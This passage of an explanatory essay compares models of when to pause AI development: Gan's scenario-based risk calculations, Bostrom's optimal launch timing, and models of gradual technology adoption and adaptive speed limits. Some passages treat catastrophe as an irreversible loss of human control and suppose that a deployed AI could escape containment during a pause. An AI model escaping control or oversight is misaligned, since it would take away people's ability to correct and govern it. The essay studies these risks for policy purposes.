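Gan quantifies this trade-off using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group judges that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It judges that the probability would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk.

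Gan represents the second judgment as a 12-month pause at the start of the period, during which the laboratory continues its usual safety research. Gan calculates that each month of this research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard for the answer to be 40 percent.

Twelve months of research at this rate cut the later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been, which reduces cumulative risk from 1.39 to 0.49. Waiting adds only 0.02, because the first model is not yet very dangerous. The total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

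The 40 percent is therefore a target to which Gan fitted the model, and is no evidence that a pause would work. Gan says the scenario's numbers are judgments, not estimates, and that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Many people would also start from a lower risk. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a probability between 5 and 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and research were equally productive, the same pause would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

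The case for some pause at the start does not depend on the exact 8.3 percent figure. Gan's condition for a short pause is the one given above for a one-year pause, with months in place of years. At the start, a month of research removes about 0.12 of cumulative risk, while a month of waiting adds about 0.002. Waiting would still lower risk overall if research were only a fortieth as productive as in the scenario, but by much less. At a tenth of the fitted productivity, a 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 72 percent.

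### What would reverse Gan's advice

A pause can come too late. Three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario falls in the last three months, when capability rises very fast. By then the current model is dangerous to keep in use, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. At the usual rate of safety research, the value of pausing turns negative at month 15.9.

Safety knowledge may also become obsolete. In the scenario, if a laboratory pauses for a year at the start and moves all the compute it would have used to build stronger models into safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. If half of what researchers learn about the first model no longer applies to the last one, the probability falls only to about 31 percent. If research also becomes three times as productive over the period, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2.

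Chips keep improving and accumulating while a laboratory pauses, so it can go faster when it resumes. In Gan's model, this acceleration lowers the risk because the hazard from building new models is linear and the laboratory spends less time with the dangerous later ones. Even if nobody learned anything about safety, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points because of the faster progress afterwards. With a convex hazard, catching up like this could instead raise the risk.

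Rivals limit how long a laboratory can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading developer stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan therefore allows 30 months for the whole period and asks whether a regulator could also guarantee that the hazard never exceeds about 5 percent a month. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times this limit. Even if all compute went to safety research, learning enough to meet the limit would take at least 17 months. If research is less than about 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no division of compute can meet both the deadline and the limit. A regulator would then have to accept more danger or risk losing the lead to a rival.

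### Waiting before a single dangerous step

The trade-off is simplest when nearly all the remaining danger lies in one step. Suppose that launching a superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe with probability $p$ and would otherwise put an end to existing dangers. Safety research lowers $p$ at a proportional rate $m$, while existing dangers carry a hazard rate $s$. A short wait reduces the launch risk at the rate $mp$, but at the rate $s$ it risks losing a future that had a chance $1-p$ of going well. Waiting therefore improves the chance of survival as long as

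$$mp > s(1-p)$$

The best time to launch is when $p$ has fallen to $s/(s+m)$. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes an earlier model with the same rule, which is to launch when the chance of success, $1-p$, is growing at a proportional rate equal to the background hazard.

Bostrom's own model has a different aim, which is to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. Existing people die at a rate $d_0$ of 1 in 40 a year, mostly from disease and ageing. After a successful launch, better medicine would reduce this to a rate $d_1$ of 1 in 1,400. If the launch risk starts at $p_0$, the best delay is

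$$t^* = \frac{1}{m}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(d_0+m)}{d_0-d_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table compares this with the delay that maximises the chance of civilisation's survival, starting from a launch risk of 50 percent. Existing dangers carry an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year in the survival columns.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Delay for existing people's life expectancy | Risk at launch | Delay for civilisation's survival | Risk at launch |
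|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | 50 percent | 170 years | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 years | 19 percent | 38 years | 0.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 4 years | 3 percent | 8 years | 0.1 percent |

The delays differ because a year of waiting does far more harm if every ordinary death is counted. The death rate of existing people is 25 times the extinction hazard assumed here. According to a preface to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk but left that for future work. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he also said that counting only existing people was not a position to endorse all things considered. The short delays in the paper are therefore not estimates of the safest pace.

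The survival columns depend on the strong assumptions that research can keep lowering the launch risk by the same proportion for decades and that existing dangers never get worse. If safety research makes no progress, launching immediately gives the best chance of survival, however risky the launch is, because waiting only adds state risk. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the launch soon becomes about as safe as it needs to be. If existing dangers are likely to fade by themselves, there is less reason to launch at all.

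### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom expects safety research to advance rapidly for a short time once a system capable of superintelligence exists, then to see diminishing returns. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. He therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

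Gan's basic scenario instead favours a pause at the beginning. The disagreement is partly about when safety research is most productive and partly about how dangerous it is to wait with a powerful system. In Gan's model, the latest AI is in use during a pause and may escape control at any time. In Bostrom's basic model, a system awaiting deployment adds nothing to the existing hazard, so researchers can take their time studying it. A late pause therefore makes more sense if developers can keep the system contained, while stopping earlier is safer if it could escape or a thief could copy it. Bostrom recognises that systems close to superintelligence could make the world more dangerous before any launch, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and that this would shorten the best pause.

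A pause may also fail for practical reasons. Bostrom warns that work could move to less careful developers, and that a pause imposed too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when a pause would do more good. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban and lead to stagnation.

A fixed launch date is rarely the best plan when researchers can test a system's safety while they wait. In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and each test gives some information. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

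### Learning whether a technology is dangerous

Uncertainty can make a slower pace safer even if waiting does nothing to improve the technology. Suppose ten planned experiments are equally likely to be all harmless or to carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each. In five years, a separate study will show which is true. At one experiment a year, researchers will have run five by then and can cancel the rest if they are dangerous. At two a year, they will have run all ten. The chance of catastrophe is 2.5 percent at the slower pace and 4.8 percent at the faster one, although the hazard is linear in both cases.

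This depends on information arriving with time. If researchers could discover the danger only from the fifth experiment, they would run five experiments before discovering it at either pace, and slowing down would not help.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the first kind of learning. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. Society therefore does best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage.

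The numerical example starts with a 20 percent probability that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot abandon it. The probability that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

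If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more promising technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector that cannot switch back loses more if the technology improves faster. Second, faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay at the start matters less by comparison.

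That result reverses if the damage in a sector is smaller than the benefit. Faster growth is then a reason to adopt faster, though still gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman add that quick adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

Their most important assumption for the question of pace is that society learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* examines what happens if regulators learn from real-world use instead. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals harms sooner, especially if people can reverse it. This is a good argument for trying out a new office tool quickly, but a poor one for running an experiment that could end civilisation, since nobody would be left to apply the lesson. For existential risks, learning from use helps only if smaller accidents or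 other warning signs come first.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both ways of learning. In its model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it gains more than society if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology, given what it knows so far, and forbids the firm to go further. The regulator revises the limit as evidence arrives, and the firm pays no tax as long as it stays within the limit.

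Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns. The firm is keener on the technology than society is, so if it stays below the limit, perhaps because it has seen signs of danger, society would want it to hold back too. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only policy with that guarantee which the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

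Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator may still allow rapid growth if the evidence is reassuring or if most of it comes from using the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit for AI should be. In June 2026, they judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

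Neither Acemoglu and Lensman nor Koh and Sanguanmoo model any danger from the technology that society already has, so waiting in their models delays the benefits of the new technology but exposes no one to state risk. If existing technology is dangerous and the new technology might make it safer, each year spent gathering evidence is also another year of exposure to the existing danger. A regulator concerned with survival would then have to compare the danger of that year with how much later risk the evidence is likely to prevent.
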